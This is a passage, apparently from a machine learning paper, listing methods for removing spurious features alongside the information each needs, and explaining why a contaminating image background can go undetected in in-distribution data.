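| Object and background subspaces | Masks separating object from background |
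| Project and Probe | A few examples from the new domain |
| *Learning to Predict Zero* | Domain labels |

The methods that need the least information rely most on identifying the irrelevant feature from in-distribution data, where it must vary widely, be associated with errors, or be only weakly related to training accuracy. A contaminating background may have none of these properties. It can raise the activation of useful neurons on every in-distribution image and cause no errors until the background changes.
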